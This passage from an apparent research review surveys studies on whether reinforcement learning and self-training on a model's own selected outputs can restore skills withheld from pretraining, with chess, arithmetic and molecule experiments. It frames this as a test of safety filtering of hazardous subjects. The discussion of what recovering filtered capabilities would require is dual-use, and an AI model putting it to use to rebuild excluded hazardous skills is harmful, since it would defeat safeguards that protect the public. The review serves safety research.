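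Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one maths dataset, once by supervised fine-tuning on the dataset's solutions and once by reinforcement learning on only the model's own solutions. Supervised fine-tuning maintained or raised coverage on all six benchmarks, while reinforcement learning lowered it on four. On Minerva, the reinforcement-learning model solved 40.8% of problems on the first try, compared with 36.0% for the supervised model. With 256 tries, the supervised model solved 66.9% and the reinforcement-learning model 55.2%.

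### How training loses rare answers

Unlike the idealised loop, real training can make correct answers disappear, because it samples only a few answers at a time and changes weights that all questions share. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) links the losses to questions that the base model answers correctly less than 10% of the time but has a fair chance of solving within 256 tries. If the model answers a question correctly 1% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight answers contain no correct one to learn from. Meanwhile, training on easier questions keeps changing the same weights, so the rare correct answer may vanish before training has reinforced it.

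Zhou tested this explanation by keeping the model close to its original behaviour on such questions and training normally on the rest. This improved both first-try accuracy and coverage compared with ordinary training. Liu (2026) proves in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* that if each of a model's strategies is the only one that solves some question, every gain in first-try accuracy lowers success on some other question. This does not hold if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every question.

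These losses matter for excluded skills because filtering is meant to make a skill this rare or rarer. Ordinary reinforcement learning on a broad mix of questions could then remove what little of the skill remains.

But a low score after training does not prove that the model has lost the ability. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, studied Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. A program can list every solution, so they could measure the share of all solutions that a model found in 320 samples. In one training run on Qwen2.5-3B, this share rose from 9.7% to 33.7% by step 50, then fell to 11.1% by step 275. Over the whole run, first-try accuracy rose from 0.1% to 28.5%.

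Most of the narrowing occurred at the first arithmetic step. When Zhou and Li supplied the first number and operation of solutions that the final model seldom started, its success rate at completing them rose from 1.8% to 21.2%. The model could therefore still complete many solutions that it seldom started. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports a compatible result for arithmetic: reinforcement learning changed the distribution of outputs without reshaping the model's internal representations of reasoning errors.

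The rise before step 50 is harder to interpret because fewer than 3% of the base model's outputs had a valid format, so part of the early gain must have come from learning the answer format. Still, the run shows that comparing only the first and last models can miss a temporary expansion. Wu and colleagues saw smaller temporary expansions on two maths benchmarks, and both had disappeared by the end of training.

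### Experiments that find expansion

Yue and colleagues suggested that reinforcement learning might achieve more if models could interact with an environment over several turns. Zhai, Shao and colleagues tested this in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) using PASS@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each can include up to T rounds of tool use. With T = 0, this is ordinary pass@k.

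The second number matters because more attempts cannot always make up for fewer rounds. To find the nationality of a film's director through a search tool, an agent has to look up the director and then search for that person. An agent allowed only one search per attempt cannot do this, however many attempts it makes, unless it already knows one of the answers.

Zhai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions, rewarding it when its final answer matched the correct one. They gave the base and trained models 64 attempts at each test question, with up to five rounds of search. On 100 questions that needed chained searches, the trained model solved five that the base model missed and missed one that the base model solved, raising the total from 77 to 81. The base model did slightly better on the first attempt, but the trained model's lead grew with the number of attempts, the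 opposite of what Yue and colleagues found.

The researchers call this a genuine expansion, but the numbers are small. If each of the six changes had been equally likely to go in either direction, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time. On 100 maths questions, which the training did not include, three questions changed in each direction. The base model would also have about an even chance of failing all 64 attempts at a question it solves 1% of the time, so it may already have been able to solve some of the "new" questions.

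The results also don't tie the expansion to chained searches. On 100 questions that needed two independent searches, the trained model again gained five questions and lost one. Chained searches mattered more in a comparison with supervised fine-tuning on the same 200 questions. The reinforcement-learning model solved nine chained questions that the supervised model missed, and missed one that the supervised model solved. This is better evidence that reinforcement learning beat imitation than that it went beyond the base model.

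Zhai and colleagues' explanation is close to Yue's. They attribute the gain to training reweighting the base model's existing strategies towards those that more often led to a correct answer. Both models gained little from searching beyond two rounds, so the trained model had not learned to search in longer chains.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a much larger effect with a different method. They trained five models in three rounds. In each round, the model first attempted every training problem up to 256 times, to identify those it solved rarely or never. A teacher model wrote solutions to 20 of these problems, and the original model trained on those solutions. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on a range of problems chosen to be hard but within the model's reach.

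Curriculum training raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models across three maths benchmarks, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. After curriculum training, the models could solve 226 of the 538 questions that the base models had left unsolved. However, 350 questions were unsolved after training, which implies that the models also lost the ability to solve 38 others. These counts are best read as approximate, because for one model the paper lists 86 unsolved questions where its own percentages imply 53.

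Part of the gain may come from the testing conditions. Cai and colleagues report that an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved only 16.7% of the 2024 AIME, an American maths contest, within 256 tries, while Wu and colleagues measured 83.3% for a distilled DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters. A tight limit on answer length or a strict format could explain the lower score, and training might then have taught the model to finish its answers properly. The clearest gain came from LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, where pass@256 rose from 73.6% to 88.0% with the curriculum and fell to 55.4% with ordinary reinforcement learning.

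The experiments differ in what could enter the model's attempts:

| Study | Task | Source of attempts | Selector | Change in coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Maths, code, puzzles and facts | The model's own samples | Mostly automatic answer checkers | Net loss in all six main comparisons |
| Zhai and colleagues | Questions needing chained searches | Own samples, with text from a search tool | Automatic match with the correct answer | 5 gained and 1 lost out of 100 |
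| Cai and colleagues | Contest and textbook-style maths | Own samples, after training on a few teacher solutions | Answer checker, with problems chosen by difficulty | Average gain of 9.8 points at 256 tries |

The selectors are similar, so they probably do not explain the different results. Exploration differs much more. A search tool adds text the model did not write to its attempt, and a teacher's solution can show the model a method it would almost never sample. Both bring in knowledge from outside the model. Cai and colleagues' result shows that a small amount of help can make reinforcement learning productive on problems where it had stalled, but not that a model can make the same progress using only its own samples.

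Practising on easier problems can sometimes teach a model to solve harder ones without a teacher. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) trained a model to find paths through branching graphs. The model could not originally solve the hardest version of the task, but learned to do so when the researchers mixed easier versions into its training. The paper suggests that the easy tasks taught it useful routines, such as following a branch to its end and then backtracking, which made a successful attempt at the hard task more likely. This method required problems of graded difficulty with checkable answers, but no written solutions.

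### Why the studies disagree

*Primitives and Paths* argues that the two sides are mostly describing different starting points. If a model already produces complete solutions often enough, reinforcement learning makes them more frequent but changes coverage little. If it can perform all the steps but seldom combines them, training may produce previously unseen solutions, provided that a few attempts succeed and earn a reward. If it lacks some of the steps, training on its own samples is likely to stall.

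This account fits much of the evidence. Most of Wu and colleagues' models began with high coverage, so they had little left to gain. On the puzzles where ProRL did expand coverage, the base model may well have had the component skills but not the ability to combine them. The account also explains why a graded series of problems can help, since the model can learn steps from the easy problems that it needs for the hard ones.

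The same paper shows that a test can easily miss an ability a model already has. Gemma-3-1B solved none of 150 test puzzles in 64 tries each, yet reinforcement learning raised its average first-try success rate to 48%. According to the training logs, it had solved 6 of 2,000 training puzzles at least once before reinforcement learning began. Two Qwen models with the same preparation and the same zero score on the test puzzles made no progress.

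Those few successes are a reason for caution about sudden breakthroughs. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes runs in which a model made almost no progress for a long time and then quickly learned to write programs that passed all the tests. This happened with two model families and on tasks that included simulating bouncing balls. The paper presents this as evidence that reinforcement learning can discover new procedures. That may be right, but repeated selection starting from a very rare success also produces a long plateau followed by a jump.

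### Training without a prompt or a selector

If some gains come from abilities the base model already had, a selector may not always be necessary. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed both the selector and the prompt. They gave base models only a start-of-text marker and let them continue from there. They then fine-tuned each model for 40 passes over about five million tokens of its own text.

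After self-training, Qwen2.5-0.5B improved on tests of reasoning, maths and code. Its gains on science questions and everyday reasoning lasted, but the largest gain on school maths came early and then faded. Training on the same amount of ordinary text from a public collection did not produce the gains in maths and code. LLaMA-3.2-1B did not improve in maths, became substantially worse at code, and gained only modestly on multiple-choice tests, where ordinary text often worked just as well.

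The source of the text also mattered. Qwen2.5-0.5B learned most from its own text, followed by text from Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model in the same family. Text from Qwen3-8B, a stronger model with a different training recipe, helped less, and text from LLaMA-3.2-1B often did harm. LLaMA did not gain more from Qwen's text than from its own, so Qwen's text was not simply better.

Alemohammad and colleagues propose that pretraining leaves a model with abilities that its ordinary outputs do not fully show, and that training on compatible text brings them out. They call this "latent capability resurfacing". They ruled out some simpler explanations. Samples that resembled the maths test helped no more than samples that didn't. Qwen assigned almost the same average probability per token to its own text and to LLaMA's at the highest sampling temperature, but only training on its own text improved its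 reasoning.

The hypothesis is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Without separate evidence of what each model learned in pretraining, almost any result would fit, because improvement can be taken as a sign that the ability was already there and lack of improvement as a sign that it was missing. The main tests also scored single answers, so they could not distinguish an ability to solve new questions from greater reliability on old ones. The researchers acknowledge that they did not directly measure why some text is compatible with a model. The experiments generated text only once, from small models, so they do not show what further rounds would do.

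One result suggests that this kind of training would be a poor way to recover specific facts. The researchers gave Pythia-6.9B the openings of passages from its training data, which is public. The model completed about 540 ordinary text passages word for word before self-training and about 34 afterwards, even though its score on science questions rose by about 2.5 percentage points.

### When nobody knows what the base model learned

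The developers of Qwen and LLaMA have not published their full training data. If one of these models starts solving a new kind of problem, outsiders cannot check whether its pretraining data included such problems. Sampling the base model is inconclusive, because a rare skill may not appear in the samples. The training data for OLMo-2 and Pythia is public, but Wu and colleagues did not use it to establish which skills were missing, and Alemohammad and colleagues used it to study memorisation.

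Leaving a skill out of the reinforcement learning does not guarantee that the model lacks it either. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) trained models on Countdown puzzles with three or four numbers. The 1.5-billion-parameter model then solved nearly 70% of five-number puzzles within 32 tries. In another test, the researchers removed every solution of the form A/B + C, along with its longer variants, from the reinforcement-learning data, and the model still learned to produce them. This is real generalisation from the training puzzles, but the base model had almost certainly seen expressions of that form in pretraining, so the experiment cannot show that it would have learned to produce them without that exposure.

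The gains from self-training in ordinary models may depend on related material that a safety filter would have removed, so they may not carry over to filtered models. The failures may not carry over either, because many of the models that failed to gain new abilities could already solve most of the test questions, whereas a filtered model should have many left to learn. To find out whether either result carries over, researchers need models whose training data they control, so that they know a skill was missing before self-training began.

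## Experiments that withhold a skill and then apply reinforcement learning

Some researchers get this control by creating the training data. They train a small model from scratch on generated stories or puzzles that leave something out, then apply reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check, without providing worked solutions. Other studies start from an existing model and teach it invented facts or functions that can't have been in its earlier training data. Both designs come close to running the generate-select-retrain loop on a model with a known gap.

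### Leaving out a setting

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, ran the most complete experiment of this kind. They trained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of arithmetic word problems. Their software creates a chain of calculations, then turns it into a story about zoos, schools or film festivals. The same calculation can appear in any setting, and they measured difficulty by the number of operations. An answer counts as correct only if every intermediate step is right, so lucky guesses don't inflate the scores.

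To test transfer to a rare setting, the researchers pretrained models on zoo problems with 2 to 20 operations and school problems with only two. School problems made up 0%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the pretraining data. The researchers then trained each model with reinforcement learning on about 200,000 problems with up to 20 operations, half about zoos and half about schools.

Reinforcement learning failed to transfer to the school setting when school problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data. When they made up 1% or more, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations, with gains of up to 60 points in pass@128. A model that had seen only the simplest school problems could solve longer ones by using what it had learned about long calculations from zoo problems.

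Zhang and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the school problems in pretraining and their share of the practice:

| School problems in pretraining | Share of school problems in practice | Result on school problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | No transfer |
| 0.1%, two operations only | 50% | No transfer |
| 1%, two operations only | 50% | Success up to 20 operations |
| 1%, two operations only | 0% or 1% | Little transfer |
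| 1%, two operations only | 10% | pass@128 up by more than 76 points |
| 0.1%, from 2 to 20 operations | 0% | Substantial transfer |

The last row shows that 1% is not a general threshold. When the examples covered every level of difficulty, 0.1% was enough, even though the model never practised on school problems. The experiment also used a single corpus size, so it doesn't show whether the examples' share of the corpus matters or their absolute amount. Here 1% is roughly 100 million tokens, but in a corpus of 10 trillion tokens it would be 100 billion. A hazardous speciality could easily make up less than 1% of ordinary web text before filtering.

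The model could do all the arithmetic but still scored 0%, likely because it had never written anything about schools and so produced almost no correct attempts to reinforce. Its reward stayed flat throughout practice. A language model filtered for safety would still know most of the vocabulary and a good deal of related science, so the 0% result probably overstates how completely a real filter would block this kind of learning.

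In the rows with 1% in pretraining, practice on zoo problems alone did little for school problems, so the model also needed a reasonable number of questions in the rare setting and a way to check its answers to them. Someone running the loop on a filtered model would presumably need both for the excluded subject.

### Problems longer than any in pretraining

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues limited pretraining in all three settings to problems with at most 10 operations. Within 128 tries, the model could solve some problems with 11 to 14 operations but almost none with 15 to 20. They then gave copies of the model practice problems of different lengths.

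Reinforcement learning on problems no longer than those in pretraining raised first-try accuracy but not pass@128, much as Yue and colleagues found for ordinary models. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 by up to 42 points, both on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which appeared in neither pretraining nor reinforcement learning. Training on problems with 17 to 20 operations helped little, because the model almost never solved one.

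In this experiment, practising on permitted tasks led the model to produce samples that showed the missing skill. The skill required only longer chains of operations the model already knew, and the intermediate problems gave it enough successes to learn from. Zhang and colleagues suggest reassessing which problems are just within reach as the model improves, and practising on those. That would extend the method over many rounds, but the experiment doesn't show how far the model could improve this way.

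The gain from reinforcement learning still depended on pretraining. When the researchers varied the share of harder problems in the pretraining data, the gain was largest, at more than 22 points on the longest problems, when harder problems made up about a fifth of the data. With almost none, the model had learned too little for reinforcement learning to improve on, and with more than a fifth, it had less left to gain.

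### New combinations of known parts

The long problems are a simple case of combination. *Primitives and Paths* describes a stricter test by Yuan and colleagues, who taught a model individual functions such as f and g but withheld the combination f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning could then teach the model to combine the functions, and this ability carried over to new settings.

Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, did something similar with facts. They invented biographies of people and trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B to answer questions about them. Some questions required facts the model had memorised, some required facts supplied in the prompt, and the combined task required both. For example, the prompt might name a magazine's new chief editor, and the model would have to recall who that editor's business partner was and what the partner did for a living.

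After supervised training on the two separate skills, the model correctly answered 28% of combined questions that linked familiar relations in a new order. Reinforcement learning on 12,800 combined questions raised this to 61%. On questions involving a relation that was absent from the practice questions, accuracy rose from 24% to 51%. The model trained with reinforcement learning still scored higher than the earlier model when both had 512 tries, so reinforcement learning had probably done more than make common answers more frequent.

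When Cheng and colleagues taught only one of the two skills first, the same reinforcement learning produced much weaker generalisation. They also examined questions that a model with both skills failed before and after reinforcement learning. Before it, 86% of the model's first errors came from misusing facts in the prompt. Afterwards, 70% came from failing to recall a memorised fact, usually late in the chain. Reinforcement learning had taught the model to connect the two kinds of fact, but its answers still depended on what it could recall.

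The questions with an unpractised relation are weaker evidence about missing knowledge than they first appear. The model had never practised answering questions with that relation, but the researchers made sure that the necessary facts, such as who a person's advisor was, were available. The model also probably knew from its original pretraining what words such as "advisor" meant.

*RL Grokking Recipe* reports a large gain in a model's ability to combine programming skills. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write simulations of bouncing balls, using 1,000 problems for each of six features, such as gravity or a moving container. They tested it on pairs of features that it had not practised together. It solved almost none of these problems before training and 60–70% afterwards. The paper suggests that programs are unusually easy to combine because a model can merge the code for two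 features without inventing a new method. Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar simulations, so the experiment is better evidence that practice helps models combine skills than that these combinations were entirely new to the model.

Reinforcement learning does not work if a model knows the parts of a solution but never combines them. In its tests, *Primitives and Paths* found that a modest amount of supervised training on combinations gave such models a few successes, and reinforcement learning then worked.

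Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* that practising single steps helps much less than practising combinations. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 24 functions that transform strings of text, using chains of three functions, and tested it on new chains of four. The model scored 4.8% before reinforcement learning, 14.8% after reinforcement learning on single functions and 42.6% after reinforcement learning on chains. In another test, they left eight functions out of the reinforcement learning, although the model had already met them in supervised training. This hurt its accuracy on chains containing those functions, and adding examples of the functions on their own did little to help with the longer chains.

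### A missing part

The evidence is less encouraging when supervised training leaves out a component skill. Kong and colleagues kept four of the 24 functions out of supervised training but included them in reinforcement learning. The prompts gave only a function's name, such as f₇, so the model had to infer what the function did from whether its own final answers were right. On new three-function chains, reinforcement learning raised this model's accuracy from 15% to 36%, compared with 22% to 55% for a model that had seen all the functions in supervised training.

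The model may have learned very little about the missing functions, even though this result looks like partial recovery. If the test chains used all 24 functions equally often, about 42% of them contained at least one of the four missing functions. A model that failed all of those chains and otherwise matched the fully trained model would score about 32%, not much below the 36% observed. For chains of two functions, the same calculation gives 47%, compared with 52% observed. Separate scores for the chains with missing functions would show whether the model learned to use them.

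Kong and colleagues also show mathematically that selection acts on a single step much as it does on a whole output. For example, if a step appears in 1% of attempts and raises the chance of success from 10% to 60%, it appears in about 5.7% of the successful attempts. A step that appears in no attempts stays at zero after selection.

RL Grokking Recipe reports two failures of this general kind. In one, the model trained on bouncing balls kept scoring near zero on problems with qualitatively different motion, such as a ball that repeats the same path forever. The paper attributes this to those problems needing a new solution method. That explanation is plausible but not certain, because a fully correct simulation should handle a repeating path like any other.

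The other failure was on Manufactoria, a puzzle based on a 2010 browser game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a small programming language for it, so no model could have seen the language during pretraining. On one family of puzzles, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved nothing in 128 tries, and ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress. The researchers then rewarded the model for each test its program passed, and later switched to rewarding only complete solutions. After a long plateau, the model learned to solve essentially the whole family. On a harder family, partial credit slightly raised the number of tests passed, but the model never produced a complete solution.

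The success relied on a selector that could recognise partly correct programs. The prompt also explained the rules of the new language, and the model already had general programming knowledge from pretraining. Related practice helped only when it required a similar method. Puzzles about matching colour patterns prepared the model for the target family, but equally difficult puzzles that treated colours as binary numbers did not.

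### How sharp the boundary is

These results support a distinction between a missing combination and a missing part, but how a task divides into parts depends on who divides it. Reversing a word can be seen as one step in a chain of text transformations or as a combination of smaller steps that copy letters in a certain order. Primitives and Paths therefore treats the two cases as regions of a continuum. It also warns that failing a test of one part doesn't prove that the model lacks it, because the test may present the part in an unfamiliar way.

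In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small models on nine million games in which a player must get past obstacles such as a locked chest. A key usually opens the chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After two failures with the key, the hammer is more likely to work. They varied how often the training games showed a player switching tools at that point, from about once in 23 decisions to once in 23,000.

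When the switch appeared in the games once in 23 decisions, 21 of 30 reinforcement learning runs learned it. When it appeared once in 232 decisions or less often, none of 90 runs did. Those runs reduced the small probability the model had given the switch by a quarter to a half, because using the key kept earning rewards.

Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch tools on none of the nine test obstacles, 53 learned to switch on all nine, and only 19 fell in between. Successful runs learned a general rule about changing tools after repeated failures. In one case, the model never tried the alternative tool on a particular obstacle during practice, but its probability of switching there still rose by 93 percentage points because what it learned on the other obstacles carried over.

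The odds of success changed more gradually. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues used GRPO and calculated in advance how many groups of attempts would contain at least one successful switch. With about 10 such groups expected, one run in ten learned the skill. With 35, half did, and with 80, nine in ten did. If one group in 10,000 contained a success, a run would therefore need about 350,000 groups for an even chance of learning the skill. That is far more than the idealised loop needs, because a perfect selector and exact retraining can build on a single success.

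A skill can also seem unlearnable simply because training was too short. At the once-in-232 level, where every run had failed, 15 of 20 runs succeeded with four to eight times as much practice. The researchers estimate that if the switch were ten times rarer still, half the runs would succeed with about 40 times the original amount. Longer practice might also have worked at 0.1% in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, where the model failed, but at 0% the model may have had too few successes for any realistic amount of practice to work.

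The gains from reinforcement learning also depend on how strong the underlying skills already are. Cheng and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to models saved at different points in their supervised training. The model saved after 2,000 steps gained far more on the combined task than the one saved after 1,000 steps, which gained little, although their scores before reinforcement learning differed only moderately. If a filter leaves a model with a weak version of a skill, reinforcement learning may therefore recover much less of it than if the filter leaves a slightly stronger version, even if the two models score similarly on an ordinary test.

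The percentage of training data that contains a skill is only a rough guide to whether a model can rebuild that skill. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) varied how strongly pretraining favoured simplifying steps at the points where they were useful. When pretraining favoured them more strongly, the model later discovered shortcuts during reinforcement learning that combined several steps. In a control experiment, the model saw a similar overall share of simplifying steps, but they were not organised in the same way, and the shortcuts did not develop as they had before.

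### Whether larger models change the result

Model size affects whether a model learns the withheld skill, but in these experiments it matters less than the training data. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues tested models from 1.3 million to 85 million parameters and found that the number of successes needed for learning varied with size, but the number of successes still predicted which runs would learn. Cheng and colleagues found the same dependence on component skills in Qwen models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters.

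In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), a model with 4 billion parameters started out better at maths than one with 1 billion, but it gained no more from reinforcement learning. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the smaller model's pretraining increased its gains. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) likewise found that how fast models improved under reinforcement learning depended largely on the amount of pretraining data, while model size helped less.

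These findings don't rule out an advantage for much larger models. A larger model may learn more from the permitted text and so start with more correct attempts, even if it gains no more from each one. In Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' terms, it could reach the necessary number of successes sooner. The models in these experiments had at most 8 billion parameters, and most were far smaller, so the experiments can't show how large this effect would be in a frontier model.

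### From toy tasks to filtered models

With the artificial tasks, researchers can know what a model has seen, but these tasks leave out much of what makes safety filtering difficult. Related material that a filter leaves in place could make recovery easier than it was in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

Other differences may make capabilities harder to recover in hazardous subjects than in the toy tasks. Answers to the toy tasks are easy to check reliably, whereas checking an answer in some hazardous subjects might require expert judgement or laboratory work. Such subjects also depend on particular facts, which repeated selection recovers poorly, while the toy tasks mostly test procedures.

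No published experiment appears to have run the full generate-select-retrain loop on a model whose developers had filtered its training data for safety. O'Brien and colleagues tested their filtered models by fine-tuning them and by interfering with their internal activity. *DETER* (2026), which studies ways to make filtered subjects harder to relearn, measures how much fine-tuning on a subject a filtered model needs to match an unfiltered one. In these fine-tuning tests, the researchers supply text containing the missing knowledge, so the tests don't measure what a filtered model could recover from its own selected outputs.

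A direct test could use a harmless subject as a stand-in. Researchers would train two otherwise identical models, one with the subject filtered out of its training data, and run the same loop on both. They would also need to retrain the filtered model on randomly chosen outputs as a control, to separate the effect of selection from that of extra training. Comparing selectors with different levels of knowledge about the subject would show how much of any recovered skill came from the model and how much from the selector.

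## Experiments that withhold a skill and then return its data

Marosi and Antal ran part of such a test. They trained otherwise identical models with and without examples of a skill, using chess and Othello games, molecules written as text, nested brackets and web pages. They then measured how much of the skill the models trained without the examples still had, and how much training on the real examples those models needed to catch up. These measurements show how much of the skill a model would have to work with before it began training on its own curated data.

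### What the rest of the corpus contributes

Marosi and Antal withheld skills by *target thinning*. A target is the token that actually comes next at a given point in the training text. They kept a fraction f of the targets that exercise a skill and masked the loss on the rest, so the model still read every token.

The main skill they withheld was replying to check in chess. A player is in check when their king is under attack, and the rules then require them to move the king, capture the attacker or block the attack. About 7% of positions in the games had the player to move in check.

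A model may reply badly to check because it lacks practice at those replies or because it plays chess badly in general. To separate these causes, Marosi and Antal compared models at equal *background loss*, the average prediction error, in nats, on held-out data outside the withheld targets. A fall from 2.8 to 1.85 nats means the typical probability a chess model gives to the move actually played rises from about 6% to 16%.

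Let odds(L, f) be the odds of a legal reply to a given check, for a model with background loss L that kept a fraction f of the targets. These odds are the probability of legal moves divided by the probability of moves that leave the king under attack. Marosi and Antal derive

odds(L, f) = f · odds(L, 1) + (1 − f) · odds(L, 0).

The odds are an average of a fully trained model's odds and those of a never-trained model (one that trained on none of the skill's targets), weighted by the share of targets kept. If the fully trained model's odds of choosing a legal move are 20 to 1 and the never-trained model's are 1 to 1, a model that kept a tenth of the targets should have odds of 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 1, or 2.9 to 1. It would choose a legal move 74% of the time, compared with 95% for the fully trained model and 50% for the never-trained one.

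The *corpus support*, τ, expresses what the rest of the training data contributes:

τ / (1 + τ) = odds(L, 0) / odds(L, 1).

Substituting this into the first equation gives

odds(L, f) = odds(L, 1) · (f + τ) / (1 + τ),

so τ works like an extra share of the skill's own examples. In the example above, τ is 1/19, so the rest of the data does as much for the skill as about 5% of its own examples would.

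The derivation assumes that withholding the targets changes what the model predicts in a position but not how it represents the position internally. This seems nearly true for chess, where the equation predicted the odds for 15 small models to within about 4% with no fitted parameters. The equation also did fairly well for a 7-billion-parameter model trained with 70% of the targets naming countries' capitals withheld. For six other skills it was off by factors of roughly 1.3 to 5.5, so corpus support is only a rough measure outside chess.

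Corpus support for replying to check fell from about 0.15 at a background loss of 2.8 nats to about 0.015 at 1.85 nats. Over that range, the odds of a legal reply grew about 1.5-fold for the model that never trained on the skill and fivefold for the fully trained model. The first model therefore got better at replying to check as its chess improved, but it fell further behind the second.

For the loop, the success rate of a model that never trained on the withheld data matters more than the gap between that model and an unfiltered one. In models with 64 million parameters, the probability of a legal reply rose from 28% early in training to 48% at the end, even though the models trained on none of the withheld targets. So a filter can look increasingly effective compared with an unfiltered model while the loop becomes more likely to find a correct output.

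### What the never-trained models could do

Under target thinning, the model still reads the replies to check, so Marosi and Antal also trained models only on games without a check, about 9% of their collection. They tested these models on the first check in games the models had not seen. Among the legal replies, the models ranked the player's move highest in 65–68% of cases, compared with 68–71% for fully trained models. A random legal reply would match the player's move 29% of the time.

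That comparison makes the never-trained models look better than they are, because it ignores any illegal moves they might have preferred. These models put only 45–52% of their probability on legal moves, compared with 85–91% for fully trained models. In a model trained by target thinning, most of the remaining probability went to moves that would have been legal if the king had not been in check.

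A harder test used pairs of positions with the same two candidate moves, one legal only on the first board and the other only on the second. A model had to prefer the legal move on each board, so one that always preferred the same move would score zero. The smallest model that had never seen a check got both boards right in 65% of pairs and the largest in 78%, compared with 93–97% for fully trained models. The models that had never seen a check had thus learned a good part of the rule itself, as well as a general sense of which moves are good.

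They probably learned it from positions without a check, where a player still may not move the king onto an attacked square or expose the king to attack by moving another piece. When Marosi and Antal also dropped the targets in such positions, corpus support fell by 63%. Dropping random groups of positions reduced support by 33% or 19%, roughly in line with the share of positions dropped.

In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a similar result for 15 grammatical patterns in small models trained on Wikipedia. For each pattern, they estimated which sentences had helped the model most, set aside those containing the pattern itself, and retrained without the top 60,000 of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus. Accuracy fell on all 15 patterns, by a median of about 12 percentage points more than when they removed random sentences of similar length and vocabulary.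 Removing the helpful sentences for one pattern lowered accuracy on the others by a median of only 0.3 points. The helpful sentences tended to share some of the pattern's structure.

Support for a withheld skill therefore comes largely from closely related material. A developer could filter that material too, but in a hazardous subject much of it would be ordinary science that the model is supposed to learn.

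Some skills get much less support than replying to check. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained models on up to 5.6 billion tokens after removing sentences that contained one of four grammatical patterns. They tested whether the models preferred a correct sentence, such as "The boy hurt himself", to an incorrect one. In the two largest training runs, accuracy fell to chance or below on three of the four patterns. For words such as "anymore", which need a negation, the drop in accuracy grew from 16 points with 68 million training tokens to 32 points with 5.6 billion. The gap in chess widened too. Accuracy stayed above chance on the fourth pattern, possibly because the filter missed some examples.

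A model that scores at chance on such a test prefers the right form about as often as the wrong one, so it could still produce plenty of right forms for a selector to keep.

In the same study, filtering out facts lowered average accuracy only a little but changed many of the facts the model got right. The researchers removed sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, along with many that mentioned only one. In the models trained on Wikipedia, accuracy on a multiple-choice test fell by 3.2 points, from 20.5%. The filtered model missed 261 facts that the full model had right, roughly 40% of the full model's correct answers, but made up for most of them by getting others right. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to the filter removing tempting wrong answers. With Warsaw gone from the data, for example, the model could choose Prague as the capital of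 the Czech Republic. Some of the filtered model's correct answers may be good guesses of this kind rather than knowledge that the filter failed to remove.

Molecules were the hardest case in Marosi and Antal's study. A common notation marks a ring by putting the same digit after the two atoms where the ring joins, so a ring of six carbon atoms is written C1CCCCC1. Marosi and Antal withheld the second digit as a training target. Where a ring should have closed, the model gave the correct digit a probability of 0.0004 and nearly always wrote another atom or began a side branch instead.

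### Returning the missing examples

Marosi and Antal then put the withheld targets back and kept training. They measured the recovery cost, which is the number of tokens a model never trained on those targets needed to reach a moderate level of skill, divided by the number a new model of the same size needed to reach it from scratch. One such level was giving legal replies to check a total probability of 60%.

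In chess, the most advanced never-trained models reached the level with 0.10–0.78% of those tokens. The lowest figures cover only a few training steps and leave out 50 preparatory steps that contained none of the returned targets. Including the preparatory steps raises the range to 3.1–7.5%.

Much of the saving came from what the models had already learned about chess, rather than from a general ability of well-trained networks to learn anything new quickly. Marosi and Antal tested this with a control rule that relabelled the correct replies by a fixed shuffle, so the model had to answer each check with an arbitrary stand-in for the right move. When training started from scratch, the shuffled rule took almost exactly as many tokens to learn as the real one. When it started from the never-trained models, the shuffled rule took 2.4–16 times as many tokens as the real one.

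The returned examples seem to have taught the models more about when the rule applies than about how to play well under it. In one model, the first million tokens moved about a third of the model's probability away from moves that ignored the check, but did not change how the model ranked the legal replies. In the molecule model, two training steps raised the probability of the closing digit from 0.0004 to 0.36.

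A model trained without a skill scores close to zero on it just before learning it, so the score is a poor guide to how much training the model will need once the data is returned. When Marosi and Antal compared pairs of models that all scored near the bottom, the scores correctly ranked the training needed 53% of the time, little better than chance. A measure of general progress ranked it correctly 85% of the time. This measure is how far past the target level a model trained with the skill would be at the same background loss. For each 2.7-fold increase in that model's odds, the training needed fell about tenfold in chess and web text, and about fourfold in molecules.

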